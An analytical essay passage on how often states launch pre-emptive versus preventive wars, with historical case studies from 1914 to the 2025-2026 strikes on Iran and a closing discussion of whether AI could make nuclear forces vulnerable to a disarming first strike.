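A more serious problem for studying pre-emption is that the databases don't record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked. A state that expected an invasion within days can't be distinguished from one that was worried about the next decade. Lindley knew of no database that could separate them. He suggested recoding all the wars for imminence, but expected this to be exceptionally difficult.

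The method also classifies some wars strangely. The Vietnam War counts as pre-emptive or preventive because the data list the United States as the attacker and North Vietnam as the revisionist. Lindley accepted that many analysts would hesitate over this, but he refused to correct individual cases, to avoid seeming to pick the ones that suited him. He expected the mistakes to cancel out.

They may cancel out and leave the total roughly right, but the method still shouldn't be trusted to identify which wars began in fear. Lindley tried a second version, in which the attacker is whichever state took the first military step of any kind, including a threat. The clear cases rose from 15 to 17, and he concluded that the choice made little difference. But his appendix shows that only nine wars are on both lists. The second version drops the 1967 war, the standard example of pre-emption, because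 the data have Syria acting first, and it adds the Second World War because they have Poland acting first against Germany.

One box of Lindley's table is closest to Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar. It contains the two wars in which neither side wanted to change anything, one in Central America in 1907 and one between China and the Soviet Union in 1929. Lindley could think of few explanations for such a war except that one side wrongly came to fear the other. Even these two cases are doubtful. The 1929 war followed China's seizure of a railway in Manchuria that the two countries had run jointly, so it is hard to see how both were content.

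Lindley's 29 per cent and Reiter's three wars are therefore compatible. If both are about right, most wars in Lindley's class were either preventive or not driven by fear.

### Wars that scholars may have missed

*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's office for long-range military analysis, argues that scholars undercount both kinds of war for moral reasons. People tend to excuse pre-emption because the attacker seems to have had no choice, so they are reluctant to grant a dictator that excuse. When German defendants at Nuremberg said that Hitler had expected a British invasion of Norway, others dismissed the claim as preposterous. Democracies like to remember themselves as victims of attack, so evidence that they considered striking first tends to disappear.

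The first half of this argument is somewhat persuasive. Germany invaded Norway partly because it thought Britain and France were about to. The attack is easy to miss because the list of wars that Lindley used has a single entry for the Second World War, and such a list cannot show a pre-emptive attack that widens an existing war.

The report is less convincing about other cases. It suggests that Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 may have been more immediately pre-emptive than China's in 1950, but Germany had been planning that invasion for most of a year, which makes it hard to see as a response to an imminent attack. The report also calls Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 "a very rich model of preemption". Russian soldiers disguised as lumbermen had been entering northern Korea, and Japan decided to fight before Russia could secure its position there, which is a preventive motive.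 Because the report treats the difference between pre-emptive and preventive war as mainly a moral one, it does little to separate them, and its longer list is not much use for correcting Reiter's.

The report's best evidence about democracies concerns wars that never happened. In 1801 and 1807 Britain attacked Copenhagen to keep the Danish fleet out of Napoleon's hands. A century later Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, repeatedly proposed to "Copenhagen" the growing German fleet, and leaked the idea to frighten Germany. King Edward VII replied, "My God, Fisher, you must be mad." Fisher had earlier considered similar attacks on the French and American fleets. All the attacks Fisher proposed or considered would have been preventive, and Britain carried out none of them. If historians have forgotten many episodes like this, governments have been tempted to strike first more often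 than we thought, which would make their restraint look stronger.

The Net Assessment report also questions whether the Korean case belongs on Reiter's list. China joined a war that was already under way, and if entering a war to save an ally is pre-emption, then the United States pre-empted in both world wars. This objection holds only if China's main aim was to rescue North Korea. If Chinese leaders expected the Americans to attack China next, China's entry could be pre-emptive even though the war in Korea had already begun. If an existing war does not disqualify China's entry in 1950, it does not disqualify Germany's invasion of Norway either.

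The table shows how far apart the lists are.

| Attack | Reiter: pre-emptive? | Van Evera: pre-emptive? | Lindley: pre-emptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan on Russia, 1904 | No | No | Yes |
| First World War, 1914 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany on Norway, 1940 | No | Yes | Not listed separately |
| China in Korea, 1950 | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| Israel on Egypt, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

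In the data, the whole Korean War is one event that North Korea started, and both Koreas are listed as wanting change. Lindley's "uncertain" rating for the war therefore has nothing to do with China.

For all this disagreement, I can find nobody in the table with a long list of clearly pre-emptive wars.

 Accepting every candidate in it would bring the total to five.

### Counting wars and counting crises

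Pre-emptive wars can be a small share of all wars even if pre-emption is likely once a crisis has begun. A leader in a crisis needs to know how often similar crises have ended in a pre-emptive attack, which the share of wars does not measure.

Schildkraut's *Where There Are Good Arms There Must Be Good Laws* (2007) applied Lindley's kind of coding to disputes instead of wars. Between 1945 and 2001 there were 1,537 disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, and 29 of them became wars. States that were not trying to change the status quo started 454 of the disputes, and 5 of those became wars. Such states therefore started 17 per cent of the wars, but only about 1 per cent of the disputes they started became wars.

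Schildkraut calls all 454 disputes pre-emptive, but his definition includes action against threats that are still some way off, so many of them were preventive at most. In most of them, no leader expected an attack within days. The rate that matters is Reiter's three wars divided by the number of times leaders have believed an attack was imminent. If that has happened six times since 1816, they struck first half the time, but if it has happened three hundred times, they did so 1 per cent of the time.

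The numerator may be too small as well. These lists include only wars that killed about a thousand people or more in battle, so they would miss a pre-emptive strike that ended the dispute quickly. In 259 of Schildkraut's 454 disputes, the state that started the dispute used force but the fighting didn't grow into a war, and some of those cases may have been small pre-emptive attacks. *Why Nations Still Fight*, a 2026 book on the causes of war, uses a data set that includes interventions as well as wars since 1945, and data like that would be a better place to look for such attacks.

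### When fear keeps the count low

Pre-emptive wars could also be rare because governments are afraid of them. Fearon (2002) described a similar problem in research on deterrence. Threats made after a challenge tend to fail in the cases where they most credibly signal that the defender will fight. Challengers that could be scared off would mostly not have made a challenge, so those that do are hard to scare. Fearon calls this a selection effect, and it can arise whenever the people whose choices create a historical case also influence how it ends.

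A hypothetical example shows how selection could lower a count of pre-emptive wars. Suppose there are 100 disputes. In 20 of them, both sides' forces are so exposed that a crisis would end in a pre-emptive attack half the time, and in the other 80 it never would. If every dispute became a crisis, there would be about 10 pre-emptive wars. But suppose leaders can see which disputes are dangerous and settle 18 of the 20 early, while 60 of the safe ones become crises. There are then 62 crises and, on average, one pre-emptive war. A scholar who saw only those crises would put the risk at under 2 per cent, although a crisis between exposed forces would still end in an attack half the time.

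Governments can also reduce the danger before a crisis starts. The United States spent heavily to protect its bombers and missiles because it feared a surprise attack. The peaceful years that followed are partly a result of that spending, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened without it. Fear of surprise might even lead a state to attack early, to stop its rival from ever gaining the ability to surprise it, and that war would count as preventive rather than pre-emptive.

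However, selection is a weak explanation if it can account for any low count. If exposed forces made governments avoid crises, the 1950s should have been quiet, but they included crises over Taiwan and Berlin. Selection probably explains part of the rarity, but it is hard to say how much. Governments can also avoid a dangerous situation only if they recognise it before they are in it.

### Why the record cannot rule out a nuclear war

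None of Lindley's 79 wars was a nuclear exchange, so the record on nuclear pre-emption is a series of years in which it didn't happen. That record is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and Reiter published his article 46 years later. For simplicity, the next table uses the same chance of a pre-emptive nuclear war for every year.

| Chance each year | Chance of 46 years without a war | Chance of at least one war in a century |
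|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 5% | 9% | 99% |

The quiet years are strong evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a year, but they barely distinguish 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent. Over a century, war is probable at the first of those rates and unlikely at the second. A selection effect also limits the evidence, since a large enough nuclear war would have left few people to compile data sets.

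The older wars don't supply the missing evidence, because most of them began with armies that took days or weeks to assemble, which left time to check a report or send an ambassador. Fearon's bargaining argument suggests that pre-emption should be even rarer between nuclear powers, because war would do them so much damage. But if Jervis is right that the last step to nuclear war would almost always be pre-emptive, the small share of past wars that were pre-emptive, 4 per cent, is no guide to how a nuclear war would start.

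## When leaders expected an attack: who struck and who waited

Counts of wars cannot show whether leaders expected an attack, or why they struck first or waited. The three pre-emptive attackers Reiter identified were Germany in 1914, China in 1950 and Israel in 1967. In October 1973 Israel learned that an attack was coming but did not strike first. Ten years later some Soviet officials may have suspected that a NATO exercise was cover for a nuclear attack, but the Soviet Union did not strike.

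### Germany in 1914

German generals thought they could beat France or Russia, but doubted that they could beat both at once. Because Russia's army was huge and slow to assemble, the generals planned to mobilise quickly, defeat France, and send their troops east before Russia was ready. The plan could work only if Germany kept its head start. On 30 July 1914 Russia ordered general mobilisation. Germany demanded that Russia stop, and declared war on Russia on 1 August.

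German leaders in 1914 believed that war was close and that delay would hurt them. They did not expect a sudden attack, because Russia needed weeks to bring its full strength to the border. But they needed those weeks to defeat France, so they sent their main attack through Belgium, even though Russia had caused the alarm.

Germany's leaders also had a strong preventive motive. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, uses the First World War as an example of both pre-emptive and preventive attack. Russia had a vast population, was industrialising, and was building railways that would speed up its mobilisation. Germany's only major ally, Austria-Hungary, seemed to be in terminal decline. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told the foreign minister that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should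 fight while it could still win. RAND concludes that Germany used the crisis as a pretext for a war that it thought inevitable. If so, Russia's mobilisation influenced the timing of Germany's attack more than the decision to attack.

Levy points out that German leaders still let Russia mobilise first, although they lost some of their head start by waiting. On 1 August the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet wrote in his diary, with satisfaction, that the government had managed to make Germany look like the side under attack.

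The political scientist Richard Betts (2003) accepts the pre-emptive label in *Striking First*, an essay with the same title as the RAND study, and treats 1914 as the starkest warning against pre-emption. Once one power mobilised, the others had to follow or risk facing an attack unprepared and leaving their allies without support. This describes Russia at least as well as Germany. Russian ministers and generals pressed the Tsar for general mobilisation because they thought war with Germany was unavoidable and feared being only half-ready for it. Other scholars, whom RAND cites, think the powers were mainly keeping their promises to allies. Fear of moving second surely sped up the last days of the crisis, but it was probably not the main reason Germany went to war.

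### China in Korea, 1950

In early October 1950 American forces crossed into North Korea and headed for the Yalu River, which forms most of the border with China. Chinese leaders had some reason for alarm, because the United States had put a fleet between China and Taiwan in June, and in August American planes had mistakenly attacked an airfield on the Chinese side of the river. Betts agrees that China feared an American attack once the advance reached the Yalu, but thinks it almost certain that none would have come. A mistaken fear can still make an attack pre-emptive, so whether China's attack was pre-emptive depends on how soon its leaders expected an American one.

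China's leaders do not seem to have expected an American invasion by any particular date. Zhou Enlai, the premier, argued that guarding the long border would tie down a large army year after year without China knowing when the enemy would come. This is a preventive motive, since it is a reason to fight now instead of living with a threat. In mid-October Mao told Zhou that if the Americans stopped at Pyongyang and Wonsan, well short of the border, Chinese troops would spend about six months training and re-equipping before they considered an attack. A leader who expected an invasion within days or weeks would hardly have planned on six months of preparation. Mao dropped that plan when he saw an opportunity to surprise MacArthur's vulnerable columns, not in response to a new threat.

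As Chinese documents have become available, historians have moved away from the view that China's intervention in Korea was pre-emptive. Allen Whiting, writing in 1960, described a reluctant government responding to a danger at its border. In the 1990s Chen Jian argued that Mao also wanted to advance the revolution at home and raise China's standing abroad, and that he leaned towards intervention before American troops crossed into the North. Thomas Christensen thought Mao feared a lasting American presence in Korea and would probably have fought even if the advance had stopped short of the Yalu. Only Whiting's account comes close to pre-emption, and even it doesn't describe an attack expected at a particular time. China's intervention in 1950 looks like a preventive attack that made very good use of surprise.

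### Israel in June 1967

The crisis of 1967 began with a false warning that Israel was about to attack Syria. The two countries had been fighting along their border, and in April Israeli pilots shot down six Syrian fighters. In May several Israeli leaders made threats that many Arabs took to mean an invasion was coming. On 13 May the Soviet Union told Egypt that ten to twelve Israeli brigades were massing against Syria and would attack between 16 and 22 May. President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt sent his chief of staff to Damascus to check. The chief of staff found no sign of the brigades, but by the time he reported back, Egyptian troops were already moving into Sinai.

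Nasser then demanded that United Nations peacekeepers leave, and on 22 May announced that he would close the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. He thought this raised the chance of war above 50 per cent. RAND quotes a historian who says commentators generally agree that Nasser neither wanted nor planned a war, but that his brinkmanship led to one.

Many Israeli decision-makers believed an Arab attack was imminent. Egyptian planes had twice photographed the reactor at Dimona, where Israel was secretly developing nuclear weapons, and some officials took the flights as preparation for a strike. Striking first also had an unusually clear advantage. The air force had a well-developed plan to destroy Egypt's planes on the ground, and Prime Minister Levi Eshkol thought the first five minutes of a war would be decisive.

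Yet Eshkol held the army back for more than two weeks. The United States had warned Israel not to attack, and Israeli leaders remembered how angrily Washington had reacted when they invaded Egypt in 1956. They tried diplomacy and waited to see whether an American plan for an international fleet could reopen the straits. By June few countries wanted to join the fleet, and American officials were hinting that they would not stand in Israel's way. Moshe Dayan, who favoured immediate action, became defence minister on 1 June. The cabinet voted for war on 4 June, and the planes took off the next morning.

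The expectation of an attack does not by itself explain this timing. Rabin, the chief of staff, was considering a strike on the Egyptian air force by 19 May, so the military case for one already existed. The main change over the next two weeks was that a strike would do Israel less political damage.

Waiting was also expensive for Israel, which had to call up its reserves to match the Arab armies. Betts notes that it could not keep them away from their jobs for long without risking economic collapse. Schelling's table assigns no loss to a side that waits while peace holds, but Israel's losses grew every day. It would therefore have had a reason to end the crisis quickly even if it had been sure that Egypt would not attack that week. Egypt could wait longer because it had a larger standing army.

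Israeli leaders had further aims. The American fleet might have reopened the straits, but some commanders objected that this would do nothing to restore Israel's reputation for hitting back. On 2 June Dayan widened the objective from a limited operation to destroying the whole Egyptian military, a step that would protect Israel for years.

Betts still considers this the one pre-emptive war that was clearly right, and thinks the circumstantial evidence of an Arab attack was as good as such evidence gets. The historian Michael Oren adds that Egyptian commanders had prepared an attack for 27 May, which Nasser called off. But Menachem Begin, who sat in the cabinet that voted for war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack. "We decided to attack him," he said. If most of the cabinet had thought so at the time, the attack would not have been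 pre-emptive. There is enough evidence that many ministers and generals expected an attack to count 1967 as a pre-emptive war, and it is a better example than 1914 or 1950. But the cost of mobilisation and the wish to restore deterrence were also reasons for striking, and nobody can say whether fear of an imminent attack would have been enough without them.

### Israel in October 1973

Six years later Israel had much better evidence and did not strike. Until the evening of 5 October 1973, Israeli intelligence rated war as improbable. It attributed the Egyptian forces along the Suez Canal to an exercise, and the Syrian build-up to fear of an Israeli attack. In the Syrian case, the security dilemma unusually worked in the attacker's favour. Israeli analysts understood that Syria might arm out of fear, so they overlooked the possibility that it was arming to attack.

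Several signs then changed their minds. The families of Soviet advisers suddenly left Cairo and Damascus, Soviet ships left Egyptian waters, and aerial photographs showed how the Arab armies had deployed. Around midnight a trusted Egyptian source reported that the attack would come later that day.

The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to mobilise about 200,000 troops and bomb Syrian missile sites and airfields early in the afternoon. Dayan, still defence minister, opposed the bombing and wanted to call up only about 50,000, because Egypt and Syria could present a full mobilisation as the start of an Israeli attack. Prime Minister Golda Meir chose a figure in between and ruled out striking first, saying, "If we strike first, we won't get help from anybody."

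RAND also notes that American officials were not convinced an Arab attack was coming, and that a successful Israeli strike would have destroyed the best proof that it was. Egypt and Syria could then have claimed that they were only responding. Any pre-emptor faces this problem, because its strike prevents the attack that would have justified it.

Schelling's model leaves political costs out, but they are easy to add. Suppose that a side that strikes first pays a political cost, c, whatever its rival does. P is still the chance that the rival attacks, and h is still the value of a successful surprise attack when peace is worth 1. Attacking is now worth (1 − P)h − c, while waiting is worth (1 − P) − Ph, as before. Waiting is better when

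P < 1 − h + c.

The political cost therefore raises the threshold by exactly c.

| h | Political cost of striking first | Wait as long as the danger is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Wait even if an attack is certain |

A side that is sure of an attack should still wait if c is greater than h. Israel seems to have been close to this position in 1973. It had held Sinai and the Golan Heights since 1967, so an Arab army had to fight across them before reaching Israeli towns, and a surprise attack would do less harm. Israel also depended more on American weapons and diplomacy, so it had more to lose by alienating Washington. One can explain almost any decision to wait by supposing that c was large, but Israel's leaders gave that reason when they made the decision.

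The attack came at about two in the afternoon, around the time the air strike that Elazar wanted would have begun. The source had said only that the attack would come before dark, but this became six o'clock as Israeli officials passed the message on.

RAND thinks Israel's decision to wait made sense, even though it probably meant more casualties and a longer war. Israel needed American support both during the fighting and in the negotiations afterwards, and its enemies had limited aims. Bombing Syrian airfields might not have stopped Egypt from crossing the canal. Israeli voters' anger over the failure to foresee the attack led to Meir's resignation, but they were much less angry about the decision not to strike.

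Israel's decisions in 1967 and 1973 are the best comparison available, because the country, the main enemies and several of the leaders were the same. Israel struck first in 1967 but not in 1973, even though it was more certain of its enemies' plans in 1973, so certainty about those plans did not decide whether it pre-empted.

### The Able Archer exercise, 1983

Able Archer was a regular NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an imaginary war in Europe. The exercise in early November 1983 came at a bad time, because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September and the United States was about to place new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Since 1981 Soviet intelligence officers abroad had been collecting possible signs of a planned nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in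 government ministries.

Much of the evidence for a serious scare comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, and from American intelligence. Gordievsky reported that Moscow had sent its stations an urgent message during the exercise about a nonexistent alert at American bases. American intelligence found that some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had raised their readiness. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence for the White House, concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

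In 1984, American intelligence agencies had judged instead that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war and that much of their alarm was for show. More recently, the historian Simon Miles has used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that the war scare is largely a myth. Soviet officers had watched earlier exercises in the series and recognized this one as an exercise. The system for collecting warning signs was still far from complete, and no record has emerged of the top leadership discussing an imminent attack during the exercise.

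Miles is more convincing about the leaders. A careful air force might raise the readiness of some aircraft during any large enemy exercise, so the Soviet decision to do so is weak evidence that anyone in the Kremlin thought war was hours away. Gordievsky's message is worrying because it shows that false information was moving through the system, but it doesn't show that the leadership believed it. Counting 1983 as a case in which leaders expected an attack and chose to wait assumes that they expected one, which historians dispute.

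The American response is clearer. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised his commander not to raise American readiness in response. He did not know how worried the Soviets might be. In Schelling's terms, his reaction slope was zero, and a zero slope on one side is enough to stop mutual alarm from growing.

### Why leaders wait

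The best-supported reason for waiting is the political damage of starting a war. RAND notes that even a state that attacks for defensive reasons may gain a reputation for aggression, find it harder to form alliances, and unite other countries against it. Many governments would therefore rather let the other side strike first.

Public opinion at home can matter as much. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, President Roosevelt did not dare ask Congress for war with Germany or Japan before Pearl Harbor. Even afterwards he asked only for war with Japan, and Congress declared war on Germany after Germany had declared war first. The episode shows how much political support a country gains when the enemy attacks first, although Roosevelt was not choosing between pre-empting and waiting.

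The political consequences of striking first vary a great deal, though, and leaders often misjudge them. In 1981 opponents of Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor feared a break with the United States. Washington condemned the raid and briefly withheld some fighter planes, but many people later approved of the attack. Germany made the opposite mistake in 1914. It took care to look like the victim in the east, then invaded neutral Belgium, which helped bring Britain into the war. Public opinion can also push leaders towards force. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy expected heavy losses in the coming elections if he looked soft on the Soviet Union.

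The argument is weakest for nuclear war. Meir could forgo a first strike because she expected Israel to survive an attack and to need allies afterwards. A leader who expected to lose most of the country's cities within the hour would have much less reason to care about an ally's goodwill.

Reiter also argues, in RAND's summary, that leaders know a crisis can create pressure to strike first, so they use diplomacy to avoid wars they would rather not fight. This is plausible for the Cuban missile crisis, but leaders can manage the pressure only if they notice that the other side feels it too. The argument fits May 1967 badly, because Israeli leaders threatened Syria without realising how seriously Arab governments would take them, and Nasser's reply left both sides with armies facing each other in the desert.

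Betts puts more weight on ambiguous warnings. An enemy that mobilises may be planning an attack or taking precautions out of fear, and the two look much alike. He argues that the harm from starting a war is certain, while the enemy's attack is never completely certain, so anyone who wants to strike first has to justify it.

This is good advice in most crises, but it is an incomplete explanation. Waiting can also be a serious mistake, and ambiguity makes the fear of surprise attack possible. A government unsure of the enemy's plans will therefore hold back if it has little to lose by waiting, but may become frightened if it has a lot to lose.

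The RAND study combines the two considerations, how certain the enemy's attack is and how much better it would be to strike first, and includes political and moral costs in the second. Striking first is attractive only if both are high, which seldom happens. If the threat looks fairly certain but the advantage of striking first is small, even a slim hope of avoiding war may be worth more than that advantage. RAND puts the Cuban missile crisis in this category. American leaders knew that attacking the Soviet missiles in Cuba could start a terrible war, so they had good reason to pursue a settlement as long as there was some chance of one.

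Nobody can measure the combined advantage in advance, which weakens this approach. RAND calls Israel's choice in 1967 relatively easy, yet its case study describes three weeks of argument, failed diplomacy and a change of defence minister. After the event, one can always explain a government's attack by saying the advantage was large, or its restraint by saying the advantage was small.

The hope that a crisis will pass is often sensible. Betts notes that some Americans wanted a preventive war against Stalin in the early 1950s, and Stalin died a few years later. Others wanted to destroy China's nuclear facilities in the 1960s, and by the early 1970s Mao was a tacit ally against the Soviet Union. But these were preventive cases, which left years for something to change. The closer an attack is, the less time there is for a leader to die or a government to change its mind, as RAND acknowledges.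 Hope should therefore discourage preventive attacks more than pre-emptive ones, yet pre-emptive wars are much rarer.

The Office of Net Assessment thinks American aversion to starting wars was probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly after 1945, and RAND finds that moral objections to starting a war mattered a great deal to Truman and Eisenhower. But Eisenhower's war plans show that these objections, too, did not extend to pre-emption.

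Leaders may seldom pre-empt partly because they seldom face the choice, in which case the record contains fewer examples of restraint than it seems to. An aggressor that wants surprise hides its preparations, so its victim usually gets no chance to pre-empt. Israel had about half a day's warning in 1973, and the American fleet at Pearl Harbor had no usable warning. Betts thinks it would have been reasonable to attack the Japanese carriers on their way there if anyone had found them. RAND adds that states tend to avoid posing an obvious threat to an enemy that could eliminate that threat by striking first.

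### Attacks on Iran and the word "pre-emptive"

Because striking first is politically damaging, governments have a reason to call their attacks pre-emptive, whatever the motive. Betts complained in 2003 that the Bush administration was using the word to justify a preventive war against Iraq. Even writers who explain the distinction can confuse the two terms. The Hoover Institution essay defines both and then calls Pearl Harbor a pre-emptive attack, though Japan was not trying to forestall an imminent American attack.

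On 13 June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, missile forces and senior commanders, and its defence minister, Israel Katz, called the strike pre-emptive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year and perhaps within a few months. Iran and the United States were negotiating at the time. On the reasons Netanyahu gave, the strike was preventive, because Iran could not use a weapon it did not yet have in an imminent attack. It resembles Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor much more than its air attack of June 1967. Katz warned Israelis to expect Iranian missiles very soon, but in retaliation for the strike.

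Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, together with the United States. DeCamp (2026), in *Katz Says Israel Could Launch a 'Pre-Emptive' Attack on Iran*, reported that in July Katz called both attacks "proactive, preemptive strikes" and said there could be a third. "Proactive" could describe any attack that comes before the enemy's, so Katz's phrase is no evidence that Israeli or American leaders expected an imminent Iranian attack in 2026.

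Zaki Shalom and Michael (2026), in *Israel must retain the right to strike Iran first in this battle*, defended "preventive action" against regimes that declare their intention to destroy Israel. "Preventive" is more accurate here than "pre-emptive". Such a declaration may be a good reason to fear a government, but it does not show that an attack is about to begin, and a government can repeat it for decades.

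The attack of June 2025 does not belong on Reiter's list of pre-emptive wars. Cabinet records from 2026 may take decades to appear, and until then, any judgment about the second attack will depend heavily on what the attackers chose to say.

Fear of an imminent attack has also appeared in this conflict, though with less publicity. In July 2026, *Western intelligence* (Eyal, 2026) reported assessments that Iran might strike Israel first. According to these assessments, Iran's motives were revenge for the death of its leader, Ali Khamenei, and a wish to exploit strains between Israel and the United States, neither of which is pre-emptive. Katz responded by threatening a "crushing blow".

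Stephen, in *Israel was 'a step away' from attacking Iran*, described Israeli security officials who feared that Iran would see Israel preparing for war and strike first. Van Evera had looked for this reasoning in the historical record and hardly ever found it.

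## Whether AI would reward the side that strikes first

For most of the nuclear age, a government that struck first could expect ruin, because its enemy would retaliate with the weapons that survived. Advanced AI might change that by making those weapons easier to find, but it might also make them easier to hide.

AI would strengthen the motive for pre-emption if it increased the first-strike advantage, but making one side stronger doesn't do that by itself. Suppose AI raises A's chance of winning a war with B from 0.6 to 0.8 if A strikes first, and from 0.4 to 0.6 if B does. A is much stronger, which may give B a preventive motive, but the first-strike advantage is still 0.2, so neither side has a new reason to hurry in a crisis. If AI raised only A's chance of winning when A strikes first, the advantage would double to 0.4 and, on Fearon's bargaining argument, there might be no settlement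 that both sides would keep.

### Three ways to disarm a nuclear power

A retaliatory force fails if an attacker can destroy all of it, cut it off from its orders, or shoot down whatever it launches. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed these possibilities in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity.

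Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar is of little use in seawater, the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. An AI system might find them by combining data from thousands of sensors on faint signs such as sounds, magnetic disturbances and the slight surface wakes that satellite radar may detect.

AI is better suited to finding mobile missile launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives a rival pictures to train a system on. An attacker would only have to narrow the search for each launcher to an area small enough to bombard with the warheads it has.

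Missile defence could then stop the missiles that survive the first strike. A defence that can stop 50 missiles is not much help against 300. But if its owner first destroys 260 of them, the defence can stop the remaining 40. A modest defence therefore helps the side that strikes first far more than the side that waits.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost has been the main obstacle to all this. If a missile costs $1 million and its interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. If the price of an interceptor fell to $100,000, the defence would have the advantage.

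Today's defences fall far short of the system imagined in Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, which would have about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The paper puts the American stock at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all.

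Pimpale thinks a disarming strike would be most feasible in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, bombers sit at known airfields, and only a few submarines are at sea. Such an attack would not be pre-emptive. In a crisis the launchers leave their garrisons and more submarines sail, so a disarming strike becomes harder just as leaders become more afraid of one. The start of the crisis is the dangerous period, because an attacker would do best to strike before the launchers disperse. Their owner, knowing this, would want to disperse them at the first sign of trouble, which could look like preparation for war. American bombers posed much the same problem in the 1950s.

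More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order one. Pimpale seems to underestimate the political consequences. In 1973 Israel gave up a conventional air strike for fear of losing American support, and a nuclear attack that killed tens of thousands of people would surely do the attacker more political damage.

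### How many weapons can survive

Nearly all of these schemes require an attacker to destroy all or almost all of the weapons at the same time. The next table illustrates how hard that is with invented numbers, assuming each attack succeeds or fails independently.

| Targets | Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying them all | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
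| 10 submarines | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 mobile launchers | 99% | 37% | 1 |
| All 110 | 99% | 33% | 1.1 |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target has only a one in three chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each target. A single survivor could be catastrophic, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

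The calculation changes if one breakthrough can expose every weapon at once. Suppose a new kind of sensor has a 90 per cent chance of revealing all 110 weapons and a 10 per cent chance of revealing none, and the attacker destroys whatever it finds. Each weapon has a better chance of surviving than in the table, 10 per cent instead of 1 or 5, but the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. If each weapon instead had an independent 90 per cent chance of being found, the attacker's chance of destroying all 110 would be about one in 100,000.

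A single method of finding enemy weapons can also fail everywhere at once, leaving the attacker's cities exposed to the entire enemy arsenal. A country can make itself harder to disarm by keeping different kinds of weapon, since a sensor that finds submarines will not necessarily find missile lorries in a forest. Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, would be more vulnerable to a breakthrough in finding submarines than Russia or China.

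### Decoys, hiding places and slow construction

Fearon applies his doubts about first-strike advantages to AI in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published with RAND. He thinks AI is unlikely to let any state disarm a nuclear power that takes reasonable care of its forces. Thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles and their operators would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy. Fearon cannot see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

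Fearon also objects to arguments that assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could find an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The Institute for Law & AI is unsure whether this is right. Fearon replies to such claims that one can always invent a power that defeats the last countermeasure, but some limits will remain. For example, if a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, no computer can determine the result before the order goes out.

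Many of the countermeasures are simple. A state can hang netting over roads, drive its launchers at night or under cloud, and play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. If it builds nine decoys for each of 100 launchers, an attacker that cannot tell them apart must hit 1,000 targets, and China has only about 600 warheads, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay arguing that AI is unlikely to undermine deterrence just by finding weapons.

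AI may help the side that is hiding, too. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks it could work as a "fog of war machine", a phrase quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives examples, such as underwater drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine and false images inserted into a satellite feed. Geist also argues that combining all the sensor data into one reliable picture may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, but the case against a disarming strike doesn't depend on that claim. Even if the problem can be solved in principle, an attacker would still have to know that it had seen through every decoy.

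Pimpale answers that a state far behind in AI would lose this contest, because each new silo would cost it more than its rival would spend to defeat that silo. This is persuasive for silos and missiles, which are expensive to design and build, but much less so for decoys, since a country does not need AI to build a cheap lorry that looks like a launcher.

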